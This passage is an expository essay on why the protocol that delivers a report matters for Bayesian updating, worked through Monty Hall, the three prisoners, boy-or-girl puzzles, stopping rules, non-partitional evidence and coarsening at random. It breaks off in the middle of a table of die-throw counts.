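# How the process that generates an agent's observations should shape its updates

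## Why the way a fact is learned changes what it shows

An agent, human or artificial, learns most of what it knows from reports such as statements, sensor readings, documents and data points. Some process always determines which reports arrive. Editors choose which events to print, patients mention the symptoms that worry them, and engineers pick the text an AI system trains on. Two agents can start with the same beliefs, receive the same true sentence, and justifiably end up with different beliefs because different processes delivered the sentence. How an agent should account for the process is a question in probability theory, and statisticians, economists and philosophers have each worked on parts of it.

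The *state* is the unknown fact the agent wants to learn, such as which of three doors hides a car. A *report* is what the agent receives. The *protocol* is the rule, possibly random, that determines which report, if any, the agent receives in each state.

### Conditioning and Bayes' rule

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely something is. If a list of states covers every case and no two can hold at the same time, their probabilities add up to 1. Each face of a fair die has probability 1/6.

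*Conditioning* is the standard way to revise probabilities on new information. If the agent learns that the die shows an even number, it rules out 1, 3 and 5 and scales up the remaining probabilities so they sum to 1. This gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/3 each. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B.

Bayes' rule follows from this formula, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 2 to 1 for a hypothesis mean that it is twice as probable as its rival, which makes its probability 2/3 if there are only the two. The *likelihood* of a report under a hypothesis is the probability of getting that report if the hypothesis is true. The rule is:

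posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A drawer holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. The agent picks one at random, tosses it and sees heads. The two-headed coin gives heads with probability 1 and the fair coin with probability 1/2, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds in favor of the two-headed coin rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which gives it a probability of 2/3. With three or more states, the agent likewise multiplies each state's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results so the probabilities sum to 1.

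### Monty Hall

The best-known case in which this goes wrong is a puzzle about a television game show. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3, shows a goat, and offers the player a switch to door 2. The puzzle is whether the player should switch.

One way to model the problem uses only the three possible locations of the car, each with probability 1/3. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, call this set the *naive space*. Opening door 3 shows that the car is not there. Removing that state and rescaling gives doors 1 and 2 probability 1/2 each, so by this calculation switching gains nothing. This is *naive conditioning*, in which the agent updates on the content of a report as if learning it were the same as its being true.

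The host, however, follows a protocol. He always opens a door, never the player's and never the one with the car. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1 he has a choice, and he opens door 3 with some probability q. Writing this down takes a larger set, the *sophisticated space*, whose members are pairs of a state and a report:

| Car behind | Host opens | Probability |
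|---|---|---|
| door 1 | door 2 | (1 − q)/3 |
| door 1 | door 3 | q/3 |
| door 2 | door 3 | 1/3 |
| door 3 | door 2 | 1/3 |

The player has seen door 3 open, so only the two middle rows remain possible. Their total probability is (1 + q)/3, and door 2's share of that is 1/(1 + q). If the host tosses a fair coin whenever he has a choice, q is 1/2 and door 2 has probability 2/3. In 600 such shows, the car is behind door 1 about 200 times, and the host opens door 3 in about 100 of those. The car is behind door 2 in about another 200, and he opens door 3 in all of those. Switching therefore wins in about 200 of the 300 shows in which he opens door 3. Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, derives the general result in one line with Bayes' rule. The prior odds on the three doors are 1:1:1 and the likelihoods are q, 1 and 0, so the odds for switching against staying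 are 1 to q.

The player sees the host open door 3 in every case, but the answer depends on q. If the host opens door 2 whenever he can (q = 0), his opening door 3 means the car must be behind door 2. If he opens door 3 whenever he can (q = 1), the two remaining doors each have probability 1/2. Naive conditioning happens to be right about this second host, because he is equally likely to open door 3 whichever of those two doors hides the car.

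Suppose instead that the host doesn't know where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 at random, and happens to show a goat behind door 3. That outcome has probability 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and each of those doors has probability 1/2, as Hutchison (1999) calculates in *What Are Conditional Probabilities Conditional Upon?*. The goat is weaker evidence for switching than it would be from a host who knows where the car is. If the car were behind door 2, the host who knows would have to open door 3, while the ignorant host would open door 2 half the time and reveal the car.

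Or suppose the host offers a switch only to players who have picked the car. The offer is then impossible if the car is behind door 2, so door 2 has probability 0. According to Gill's encyclopedia entry *Monty Hall problem*, Monty Hall, who presented the real programme, said in a letter that he offered a switch only occasionally, and that his decision depended on whether the player's first choice was good or bad. In an intermediate case, the host makes the offer to every player who picked the car and to a fraction r of those who didn't, and he tosses a coin when he has a choice of doors. The odds for switching are then 2r to 1, so the player should stay if r is below one half.

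### The three prisoners

Gardner (1959) described an older puzzle with the same structure in *Mathematical Games*, his column in *Scientific American*. Three condemned men, A, B and C, are in separate cells. The governor draws one name from a hat, pardons that man and tells only the warden. A asks the warden to name one of the others who will die. If B has the pardon, the warden should name C, and if C has it, he should name B. If A has it, he should toss a coin to choose between B and C. The warden agrees and names B. A reasons that the pardon now lies between himself and C, so his chance of having it has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. He passes the news to C, who is just as pleased, for the same reason.

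Prisoner A corresponds to the player's door, B to the open door and C to the door on offer. Gardner's solution lists the four possible combinations of who is pardoned and which answer is given. Their probabilities are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which match the four rows above at q = 1/2. A's chance of a pardon is still 1/3, and C's is 2/3.

The mistake is visible even without the table. If the warden had named C, A would have reasoned the same way and again arrived at 1/2, so he could have raised his estimate to 1/2 before the warden spoke, just by imagining the conversation. Neufeld and Finnestad (2021), in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*, call this trap a "proof by cases". The probability before a report must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible report, weighted by how likely each report is. Here that average is 1/2, but A started at 1/3. Neufeld and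 Finnestad credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with a solution, which gives the warden's statement its own variable. If A goes free, B certainly does not, but the probability that the warden *says so* is only 1/2.

The answer of 1/3 depends on the coin. The version that Grünwald and Halpern discuss doesn't specify how the jailer chooses whom to name. They consider a jailer who names C only when he has to. If this jailer names C, A learns that B has the pardon, so A's own chance is zero.

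Puzzles like this are much older than the game show. Gill (2010), in *The Three Doors Problem*, traces them to a problem about boxes in Joseph Bertrand's 1889 textbook, and Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, notes that Bertrand was already explaining how such paradoxes arise. Gardner's prisoners problem followed in 1959. The biostatistician Steve Selvin introduced the car and the doors in a letter to *The American Statistician* in 1975. The psychologists Bar-Hillel and Falk, in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities* (1982), argued that a model of such a problem should represent both the outcome and the experiment that yielded it, and in 1985 the statistician Glenn Shafer argued that protocols belong in the foundations of probability. The problem became famous in 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant told readers of her column in *Parade* magazine to switch.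 Within a year, the dispute that followed was on the front page of the *New York Times*, under the headline *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991). Craig Whitaker, the reader who sent in the question, had already distinguished in his letter between a host who knows what is behind the doors and one who does not, and said that switching helps in only one of the two situations.

### Conditioning on having received the report

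In all these cases, an agent should condition on having received the report, not just on the report's content. Hutchison argues for this rule at length. He writes Y for the content and Y* for the event that the observer has found out Y, and he replaces P(X and Y)/P(Y) with P(X and Y*)/P(Y*).

His main example is an urn of eight coins: two with heads on both sides, two with tails on both sides, and four ordinary ones. Eve draws a coin at random, takes it behind a screen, and comes back to show Adam one face. He sees a head. How probable is it that the coin has two? The prior probability is 1/4, and the probability of at least one head is 3/4, so the textbook formula gives 1/3. The right answer depends on what Eve does behind the screen:

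| Eve's rule | Probability of two heads once Adam sees a head |
|---|---|
| Show a head only if there is no tail to show | 100% |
| Toss the coin, if it is unbiased, and show the upper face | 50% |
| Show a head whenever possible | 33.3% |
| Show a head only if the coin also has a tail | 0% |

Hutchison has Eve declare her rule before the draw, so when the cover comes off, the only relevant thing Adam learns is that the coin has at least one head. The textbook formula, which uses only the probabilities of the draw, then gives 1/3 on every line. A defender of the formula can't reply that Adam has also learned how he came to see the head, because he already knew Eve's rule.

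The error can also cost money. In another of Hutchison's examples, someone chooses a two-child family at random, and a green light tells the observer that it includes a boy. The operator tosses a coin and inspects the family only on heads. If she finds exactly one boy, she turns the light on. If she finds two boys, she tosses again and turns it on only on heads. The green light comes on with probability 5/16, and it comes on for a two-boy family with probability 1/16, so the probability of two boys given a green light is 1/5. An observer who conditions on "at least one boy" thinks it is 1/3. He will therefore pay $1 at each green light for the promise of $4 if there are two boys. Although every green light is truthful, he will get back only about $4 of every $5 he stakes.

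An agent should condition on everything it has learned, including the fact that it learned it. Hutchison grants that people often do so in practice, but he finds well-known arguments that leave this fact out. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach held that any evidence a hypothesis implies must support it. If H implies E, then P(H | E) = P(H)/P(E), which can never be smaller than P(H). But H implies only E, not that anyone will report E. Hutchison imagines going to work during a flu epidemic, 20% confident that both secretaries are away, and finding a note saying that one of them is. "Both are away" implies what the note says, so by Howson and Urbach's argument his confidence should rise. Instead it falls sharply, because the person most likely to have written the note is the other secretary.

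A statement can be informative even when its content is false or irrelevant. Suppose Eve says that two plus two is five whenever the coin has two heads, and otherwise talks about the coin's metal. An observer who knows she does this can tell from the false sentence that the coin has two heads.

Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, reaches the same conclusion from the history of the formula, which began as a tool for betting games rather than a rule for learning. In the eighteenth century, Abraham de Moivre used it for games in which the first event creates a new situation and the second event has a probability in that situation. Thomas Bayes extended it to the case in which nature settles A first and someone later learns B. His argument relied on a bet on A that is called off if B turns out false. The fair price of that bet is P(A | B), and Bayes assumed that learning B does not change that price.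 Shafer objects that this step requires a separate judgement that learning B is independent of the uncertainties in the bet.

The Monty Hall problem shows how the judgement can fail. Suppose the player has picked door 1, and a bet on door 2 is called off if the car is behind door 3. Even odds are fair over all the shows in which the car is behind door 1 or door 2. But the shows in which the player sees door 3 opened are a biased sample of these. They include every show with the car behind door 2 but, if the host tosses a coin when he can open either door, only half of those with the car behind door 1.

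Shafer concludes that an agent may update on B only if a protocol specified beforehand that it might learn B. This restriction is severe. Three yes-or-no observations in a row have 8 possible complete histories, and so 256 sets of histories, and the formula for conditional probability can be applied to any set with positive probability. But the tree of possible observations has only 15 points at which the agent could find itself: the start, two after the first observation, four after the second and eight at the end. Conditioning on the fact of having learned B, which is sometimes offered as a reply, also requires such a tree. Shafer thinks it "deceptive" to leave the tree unstated, and an agent asked to state it often cannot.

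Hutchison rejects the textbook rule and Shafer keeps it for a narrower range of cases, but they would compute the same numbers if given a protocol. They also agree that the textbook number deserves little trust without one. Hutchison advises the observer of the green light to refuse the bet until he knows how the operator decides.

### Where the textbook answer comes from

Gill complains that the many textbook authors who confidently give the answer as 2/3 supply the necessary assumptions about the host's protocol and the car's placement themselves. Vos Savant's wording establishes that the host knows where the car is and that he shows a goat. It leaves open whether the producers hide the car at random and whether the host tosses a coin when he has a choice. The question is also about what to do, not how probable anything is. Authors who want an exercise in conditional probability add the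 missing assumptions because the exercise has no answer without them. Gill calls this "solution driven science". He blames the miscarriage of justice against the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk on the same habit of assuming that any unspecified distribution is uniform or normal.

Gill instead spells out what each assumption lets the player conclude. If the first pick has a 1/3 chance of being the car, a player who always switches wins 2/3 of the time overall, since switching wins exactly when staying would lose. If the car is also equally likely to be behind each door, the chance that switching wins, 1/(1 + q), is at least 1/2 for any q, so no strategy beats always switching. To say that door 2 has probability 2/3 on this particular evening, the player also needs q to be 1/2. A Bayesian who knows nothing about the host may still say it, because the door numbers are interchangeable given what that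 player knows. Gill accepts this, but warns that the probability then describes the player's information and not what would happen over many shows.

A player who only wants to win the car needs to know even less about the protocol. Gill recommends rolling a die before the show to choose the first door, and then switching. This wins with probability 2/3 wherever the producers put the car and whatever q is, and no player can do better against a host who randomises everything. So making a good decision can require less knowledge of the protocol than calculating a probability does.

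The die does not remove the need for assumptions about the host, though. Gill still assumes that the host always opens a door with a goat and always makes the offer to switch, and he treats this as a part of the story on which everyone agrees. The real Monty Hall did not behave that way. *Don't Switch! Why Mathematicians' Answer to the Monty Hall Problem is Wrong*, an article from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, similarly argues that the mathematics is fine but the assumptions are unrealistic. If the host makes the offer only to players who have picked the car, a player who rolls the die and always accepts the offer never wins, because he can switch only when switching loses him the car.

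## Writing down the procedure behind a report

The tables for the game show and the three prisoners follow a recipe that works for any report. The agent lists the possible states and gives each a prior probability. For each state, it lists the reports that might arrive in that state, counting silence as a report, and gives each a probability. These probabilities add up to 1 within each state. The agent fills in the table by multiplying each of them by the state's prior, then conditions on having received the report that arrived.

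Sometimes the agent is unsure which report it received. *Dynamic Update with Probabilities* (van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi, 2006) handles this by multiplying in a third factor. In its example, a parent thinks it 50% likely that three-year-old Mary took a cookie, and asks her. If she took it, she admits it with probability 0.3. If she didn't, she says no. Mary mumbles, and the parent assigns probability 0.8 to her having said "yes" and 0.2 to "no".

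| Mary took it | Mary said | Prior × answer × sound | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | "yes" | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.12 |
| yes | "no" | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.07 |
| no | "yes" | 0.5 × 0 × 0.8 | 0 |
| no | "no" | 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.29, and the two rows in which Mary took the cookie contribute 0.19, so the parent should now be about 66% sure that she did. This is right only if the 0.8 and 0.2 describe the sound alone, meaning that a "yes" is four times as likely as a "no" to come out as that mumble. If the parent had already allowed for Mary's reluctance to confess when arriving at 0.8, multiplying by 0.3 counts the reluctance twice. In that case, the parent should average the probability of her guilt given a "yes" (100%) and given a "no" (0.35/0.85, or 41%), weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 88%.

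Van Benthem and colleagues say that people's main difficulty with such problems is choosing the right model, not doing the arithmetic. Most of that choice concerns the likelihoods, and answering a few questions about the procedure largely determines them.

### What else the source could have reported

Neufeld and Finnestad work through an old puzzle of Gardner's in two ways. Ms. Jones has two children, at least one of them a boy, and the problem is to find the probability that both are boys. The first way lists the four equally likely families by order of birth (boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy and girl-girl) and deletes girl-girl. That leaves three, so the answer seems to be 1/3. In the second, someone draws a family at random, then draws one of its children at random and finds a boy. The probability that the other child is a boy is then 1/2.

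Suppose the information comes from a parent who mentions one child. A parent of two boys has to say "a boy", a parent of two girls can't, and a parent of one of each says it with some probability p. The likelihoods of hearing "a boy" are 1, p, p and 0 for the families BB, BG, GB and GG, so the probability of two boys is 1/(1 + 2p). If the parent mentions a boy whenever possible, p is 1 and the probability is 1/3. It is also 1/3 if the parent answers "yes" when asked whether there is a boy in the family. If the parent picks a child at random, p is 1/2 and the probability is 1/2. If the parent mentions a girl whenever possible, p is 0, and hearing "a boy" means that both children are boys.

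Yablo (2026) recounts in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that Gardner at first considered the argument for 1/2 a fallacy and later decided that the puzzle was underdescribed. In Yablo's own version, two coins, Al's and Betty's, are tossed on a stage. If the curtain closes before they land and someone holds up a sign saying that at least one came up heads, the probability of two heads is 1/3. If the audience sees one coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, and the curtain hides the other, the probability is 1/2. Yablo takes this as a reason to replace conditioning with a more flexible rule that also takes account of how a statement is likely to have come true. The orthodox alternative is to add a description of the circumstances to the evidence, which gives the same two answers here, and Yablo grants that there is nothing definitively wrong with it.

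Extra detail in a report can matter even when it seems irrelevant. Suppose someone asks Ms. Jones whether either of her two children is a Tuesday-born boy, and she says "yes". Her chance of having two boys is then 13/27, just under 1/2. In general, if each boy has some feature with probability s, independently of his brother, a two-boy family has at least one such boy with probability 2s − s², and a one-boy family with probability s. The likelihood ratio is 2 − s, and the probability of two boys is (2 − s)/(4 − s). This gives the original 1/3 when s = 1 and 13/27 when s = 1/7. It approaches 1/2 for very rare features, because a two-boy family is nearly twice as likely as a one-boy family to include a boy with the feature. If a parent instead picks a child at random and volunteers that he is a boy born on a Tuesday, the probability of two boys is exactly 1/2, as Neufeld and Finnestad point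 out, and the day makes no difference.

They also retell a card problem of Shafer's. A dealer shuffles the aces and deuces of hearts and spades and deals a colleague two of the four cards. If she answers "yes" to "Do you have an ace?", the probability that she has both aces is 1/5. If she answers "yes" to "Do you have the ace of hearts?", it is 1/3. But the dealer might ask only whether she has an ace, and she might reply, "Yes. In fact, I have the ace of hearts." If she always names one of her aces, and names hearts with probability r when she has both, the probability that she has both is r/(r + 2). This is 1/5 if she chooses between them at random and 1/3 if she always names hearts when she can. If she adds the detail only when she has both aces, the dealer can be certain that she has both.

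### When there would have been silence, and what the source knew

Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, imagines a person who would love to hear that he is popular but would rather not hear that he isn't. He could ask a loyal friend who knows the truth to speak up only if he is popular. This is pointless, because silence would then be evidence that he is unpopular. If he starts at 50%, and the friend would forget to pass on good news one time in five, silence lowers his probability of being popular to 1/6. If the friend instead promises to report either way, and forgets one time in five whatever the answer is, silence leaves him at 50%. An agent therefore needs to know whether silence is more likely in some states than in others, not how common it is overall.

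The source's knowledge can matter as much as its honesty, as with the game show host who opens a door without knowing where the car is. Suppose the Joneses have two children, and someone mentions that they have a boy. If the speaker knows the whole family and would always mention a boy, the probability of two boys is 1/3. If he has only met one of the children, in the street, it is 1/2, because a family with one of each was equally likely to lead him to report a girl. He didn't choose which child to meet, but the answer still depends on which children tend to be in the street. If boys go out more than girls, a family with one of each is more likely to lead him to report a boy, so p is above 1/2 and the probability of two boys falls below 1/2.

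Such a procedure is easy to get slightly wrong. Neufeld and Finnestad report an example of Falk's, meant as a natural way to learn only that a family has at least one boy and so arrive at 1/3, in which someone meets the parents of boy scout troop members. This works only if every boy is a scout. If each boy joins with probability s, independently of his brother, the formula for the Tuesday boy applies, and in a town where few boys are scouts the answer is close to 1/2.

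### Drawn from the hypothesis or merely labelled

A teacher has in mind a rule that picks out some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A learner sees four examples that fit it: 20, 50, 70 and 90. The rule might be "multiples of ten" or "even numbers", and all four examples fit both.

If the teacher drew the examples at random from the numbers that fit the rule, they are strong evidence for "multiples of ten", because four random even numbers would rarely all end in zero. There are 10 multiples of ten and 50 even numbers, so any particular multiple of ten has probability 1/10 under the narrower rule and 1/50 under the wider one. Each example therefore multiplies the odds by 5, and four examples multiply them by 5⁴ = 625. (This assumes that the teacher may draw the same number twice. If not, the figure is about 1,097.) Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian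 inference*, built this *size principle* into a theory of how people generalize from examples. Under the principle, smaller hypotheses that fit the examples gain on larger ones, and their advantage grows with every example.

Now suppose the learner picks the four numbers, without knowing the rule, and the teacher only says whether each one fits. The teacher would say "yes" four times under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the learner has no new reason to prefer either. The learner should have asked about a number like 34 to tell the rules apart. Psychologists call it *strong sampling* when examples are drawn from the concept, and *weak sampling* when examples are picked independently of the concept and then labelled.

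The same distinction matters to a doctor who wants to know which hormone levels are healthy. If the readings come from people already known to be healthy and all fall in a narrow band, the healthy range is probably narrow. If the doctor instead chose the levels and then looked up whether each was healthy, the "yes" answers may fall in a narrow band only because the doctor chose levels in that band.

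People seem to respond to the difference. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people's judgements followed the size principle more often when the task made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified. Even when strong sampling was explicit, they did not follow the principle consistently.

### When collection stopped

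A researcher tosses a coin 12 times and gets 9 heads. The usual test of whether the coin favours heads computes a *p-value*, the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this extreme. Which results count as extreme depends on the researcher's plan. If she planned to toss exactly 12 times, the p-value is the probability of 9 or more heads, which is 299/4096, or about 0.073. If she planned to toss until the third tail, it is the probability of needing 12 or more tosses, which is 67/2048, or about 0.033. At the conventional threshold of 0.05, the same tosses are significant only under the second plan.

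A Bayesian makes the same update under either plan. Let θ be the probability of heads. Under the plan for 12 tosses, the likelihood of 9 heads is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³, because 9 heads and 3 tails can come in 220 orders. Under the plan to stop at the third tail, the last toss has to be a tail, which leaves 55 orders and a likelihood of 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³. The factor of 220 or 55 is the same for every value of θ, so it cancels in the rescaling. Under either plan, the odds that the coin lands heads three times in four, rather than half the time, rise by a factor of 3⁹/2¹², or about 4.8.

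The reason applies beyond this example. After each toss, the researcher looks at the tosses so far and decides whether to continue. Given those tosses, the probability of her decision doesn't depend on the coin's bias. The probability of the complete record is the product of the probabilities of the tosses and of her decisions, so the decisions contribute the same factor under every hypothesis. According to the *likelihood principle*, two results support the same conclusions if their likelihoods are proportional across all the hypotheses.

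Defenders of p-values answer that they are instead measuring how often a method would raise a false alarm in repeated use. That rate does depend on the stopping rule. If a researcher tosses a fair coin, calculates the p-value after every toss as if she had planned to stop there, and stops only when it is below 0.05, she will eventually get a false alarm.

The argument for ignoring the stopping rule also has conditions. It fails if the researcher stops on a tip from someone who has examined the coin, because her decision then contains information that the tosses don't. It also fails if she reports only part of the record. Suppose she tosses until heads are ahead of tails, then reports only that heads were ahead when she stopped. Heads will eventually be ahead with probability 1 whether the coin is fair or biased towards heads, so her report doesn't help distinguish between the two.

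The full record is different, as Salow explains. If the alternative to a fair coin is again a biased coin that lands heads three times in four, a single head on the first toss favours the biased coin by 1.5 to 1. Two heads and a tail favour it by 1.125 to 1. If heads take five or more tosses to get ahead, the record favours the fair coin, and 50 heads with 49 tails favour the fair coin by nearly 900,000 to 1. Under this rule, a fair coin will produce a misleading record 62.5% of the time, but the record will never favour the biased coin by more than 1.5 to 1.

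### Evidence that forms no partition

The recipe requires the agent to respond differently to different reports. Suppose a gas alarm sounds when, and only when, there is a leak. The agent always hears the alarm when it sounds but doesn't notice when it is silent. The prior probability of a leak is 10%. The agent can learn either that there is a leak or nothing. These do not form a *partition*, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, because "nothing" is compatible with every state, including a leak. If the agent conditions on what it learns, its probability of a leak goes to 100% when the alarm sounds and stays at 10% when it doesn't. The average is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 10% = 19%, but it should equal the prior of 10%. Prisoner A's reasoning failed the same test.

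Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that conditioning on what one learns has the highest expected accuracy of any updating plan, where accuracy means how close one's probabilities are to the truth. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, shows that the proof assumes that the propositions one might learn form a partition and that one is certain to learn only truths. Without these assumptions, the best plan is to respond to learning P by conditioning on the fact that P is the strongest thing one has learned. Hutchison had suggested this rule, and Schoenfield gives an independent argument for it. In the gas alarm example, it means that an agent that has learned nothing should conclude that there is no leak.

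Schoenfield doubts that describing the evidence more carefully would avoid the problem. Someone about to turn on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it could be raining there without her learning it. Perhaps she would really learn that the radio is reporting rain, but the radio could be reporting rain while she hears only static. Or perhaps she would learn only about her own experience, but she could hear a reporter with a British accent and not notice the accent.

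Another argument for the rule uses bets. Hild (1998), in *The coherence argument against conditionalization*, re-examined the arguments that an agent with the wrong updating rule will accept bets on which it is sure to lose. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, credits Hild with an argument of this kind for conditioning on what one's total evidence is, a rule Hild called "auto-epistemic conditionalization".

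Gallow objects that these arguments assume the agent is certain to carry out its plan correctly. An agent that could reliably respond to having learned nothing would, in effect, have noticed that the alarm was silent. Gallow compares a less reliable agent to someone in a room with a screen and four buttons arranged in a circle. The screen shows a number from 1 to 4, each equally likely. Each button resets the person's probabilities, and he tries to press the one that matches the number. His hands shake, so he hits the right button 80% of the time and each of its neighbours 10% of the time, and he never finds out which one he hit. If button 2 made him certain that the screen had shown 2, he would be certain of something false 20% of the times he pressed it. Gallow argues that button 2 should instead give 80% probability to the screen having shown 2 and 10% each to 1 and 3.

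Let T_f mean that experience taught the agent f, and U_e that the agent updated as if experience had taught it e. The new probability of a claim X is the sum, over every f, of P(X | T_f) × P(T_f | U_e). For an agent that always updates on what experience taught it, this formula reduces to the rule of Hild and Schoenfield. The formula also keeps the average of X's later probabilities equal to its starting probability.

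In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) ask how accurate an agent should expect to be if it tries to follow a given plan and sometimes slips, rather than starting from a list of things the agent might learn. In one of their cases, a man is waiting in a café for an old friend, and the next person through the door is equally likely to be her or a similar-looking stranger. If it is the friend, he always recognizes her. If it is a stranger, he is equally likely to respond as he would to the friend or as he would to a stranger, and he can't tell that he is guessing. If he plans to be certain when he sees the friend and to stay at 50% when he sees a stranger, he will be certain of a falsehood in half of the cases with a stranger. The best plan is to put 2/3 on the friend when it is the friend, and to be certain of a stranger when it is a stranger. The probability that he takes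 the person for the friend and is right is 1/2, and the probability that he does so and is wrong is 1/4, so he is right in 2/3 of the cases where he takes someone for the friend.

Ordinary conditioning on facts about who came in cannot take him from 1/2 to 2/3, because neither possibility has been ruled out. Isaacs and Russell treat his guess as a calculating device rather than something he conditions on, since he need not have any opinion about what he guessed. In some of their cases, the best plan amounts to ordinary conditioning. If someone glances at an unmarked clock and is equally likely to take the hand to be at its true position or one step to either side, he should plan to spread his belief evenly over those three positions. On their approach, the analysis determines whether anything plays the role of evidence. They compare the task to designing a robot out of imperfect parts.

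The best plan can also depend on how one measures accuracy. Suppose someone receives news that warrants 90% confidence, but his confidence always ends up at 0%, 50% or 100%. Under squared error, 100% is better than staying at 50%, because its expected penalty is 0.1 rather than 0.25. Under a logarithmic score, he should stay at 50%, because the penalty for being certain of a falsehood is infinite.

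Schwarz models an agent with an imperfect temperature sensor differently. The agent shifts its probabilities across the possible temperatures without becoming certain of any, which is called Jeffrey conditioning. "Imaginary" propositions linked to the sensor's states determine the size of the shift. Schwarz acknowledges that Isaacs and Russell prove their updates optimal, which he had not done for his own.

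### Whether an agent can bias its own inquiry

The agent with the gas alarm could expect to become more confident of a leak just by waiting. Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if, given what the agent knows at the start, the expected change in the evidence's support for that claim is positive. He argues that nobody can knowingly bias an inquiry in this way without forgetting something or reasoning poorly.

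Salow argues that knowing how an author selected the facts changes what they show. This is a reply to the philosopher Derek Parfit's common-sense suggestion that someone who wants to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. A juror who has heard only the prosecution should keep an open mind if its case is about as strong as she would expect from one side alone. Similarly, a reader of a creationist book expects facts that are awkward for the theory of evolution. If they are less awkward than he expected, he should become more confident of evolution.

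A person can still choose when to stop gathering evidence. He might stop once he is 90% confident that he is popular. This may improve his chances of ending up with the belief he wants, but it doesn't bias the inquiry in Salow's sense. If he starts at 50% and updates correctly, his final probability must average 50%, so his chance of reaching 90% is at most 5/9.

Conditioning on evidence that doesn't form a partition removes this protection. Gallow describes a man who is one-third confident that he is popular. A confidant who knows the truth hides a ball under cup 2 if he is popular, and otherwise under cup 1 or cup 3 at random. The confidant then lifts an empty cup, but never cup 2. If the man learns only that the ball isn't under the lifted cup, conditioning on that raises his confidence to 1/2, whichever cup it was. Each further round doubles the odds again, so his confidence rises to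 2/3, 4/5 and then 8/9, whether or not he is popular.

Salow and Gallow agree that this is self-delusion, but they draw different lessons. Salow concludes that an agent's evidence must always settle what that evidence is. This counts against *externalists*, who hold that people can have evidence without having evidence that they have it. Many of them would say, for example, that a person looking at a red wall has conclusive evidence that it is red, while a person looking at a white wall under a red light learns only that it looks red. Salow points out that, on this view, he could ask a friend to paint a white wall red if he is popular and to shine a red light on it if he isn't. Looking at the wall could then raise his confidence that he is popular but never lower it, which he finds absurd. He admits that giving up the externalist's view of the wall without falling into scepticism is a deep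 puzzle.

Gallow keeps externalism and gives up ordinary conditioning instead. According to the standard argument, externalists have to choose between conditioning and maximizing expected accuracy. Schultheis, in *Accurate Updating*, thinks this argument relies on assumptions that externalists reject, but argues that they face the choice anyway.

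## When the procedure can be ignored

To fill in the full table, an agent has to know every report that could have arrived and how likely each one was in every state. Often it doesn't, and the table can also be too large to write down. Grünwald and Halpern imagine a computer system that tracks which of 100 people have a disease, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible states even before counting reports. Naive conditioning needs no table of reports, and statisticians have worked out the exact conditions under which it gives the right answer.

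### Coarsening at random

Suppose each report is a true statement that the state lies in some set U. When the game show host opens door 3, for example, U contains doors 1 and 2. This report is coarse because it gives the agent a set of states instead of the exact state. A protocol satisfies *coarsening at random* (CAR) if each report U is equally likely in every state in U that has positive prior probability.

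Bayes' rule shows why this is the right condition. For any state w in U,

P(w | report U) = P(report U | w) × P(w) / P(report U)

Suppose the likelihood P(report U | w) has the same value c for every w in U. The report never arrives when the state is outside U, so P(report U) = c × P(U). The c then cancels in Bayes' rule, leaving P(w)/P(U), the same result as naive conditioning. Conversely, if naive conditioning is right for every state in U, each likelihood must equal P(report U)/P(U), so they are all the same.

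Grünwald and Halpern also give an equivalent condition in terms of independence. Given that the state lies in U, whether the agent receives the report U must be independent of which state in U is the true one. The value of c doesn't matter. If a source fails to pass on nine reports out of ten, whatever the state, naive conditioning on the reports that arrive is still correct.

*Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2011) points out that an agent that has already received its report needs the condition to hold only for that report. To use naive conditioning as a general policy, the agent needs it to hold for every report that might arrive. If the host opens door 3 whenever he can, the condition holds when he opens door 3 but not when he opens door 2. From here on, CAR means that the condition holds for every possible report.

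The idea comes from work on missing data. In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin called data *missing at random* if, given the observed values, the probability of the pattern of gaps doesn't depend on the missing values. In an example from Jaeger, a patient takes a second medical test only if the first is positive. If the first is negative, the second result is always missing, whatever it would have shown, so the data are missing at random. They would not be if the doctor also skipped the second test for patients who looked healthy, because a missing result would then be a sign of good health.

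Rubin also defined a stronger condition, *missing completely at random*, under which the pattern of gaps has the same probability for all patients. Jaeger's example violates it, since the second result is missing exactly when the first test is negative. In 1991, Daniel Heitjan and Rubin extended the weaker condition from gaps to any report that narrows the state down to a set, and this became CAR.

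### Reports that overlap

Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, show how easily CAR can fail. Someone throws a fair die where the agent can't see it, and then makes one of only two possible reports: that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If both are true, a fair coin decides between them. The agent hears {1, 2, 3, 4}. Naive conditioning gives each of the four numbers probability 1/4. In 6,000 throws, the expected counts are:

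| Die shows | Throws | Reported as {1, 2, 3, 4} | Reported as {3, 4, 5, 6} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
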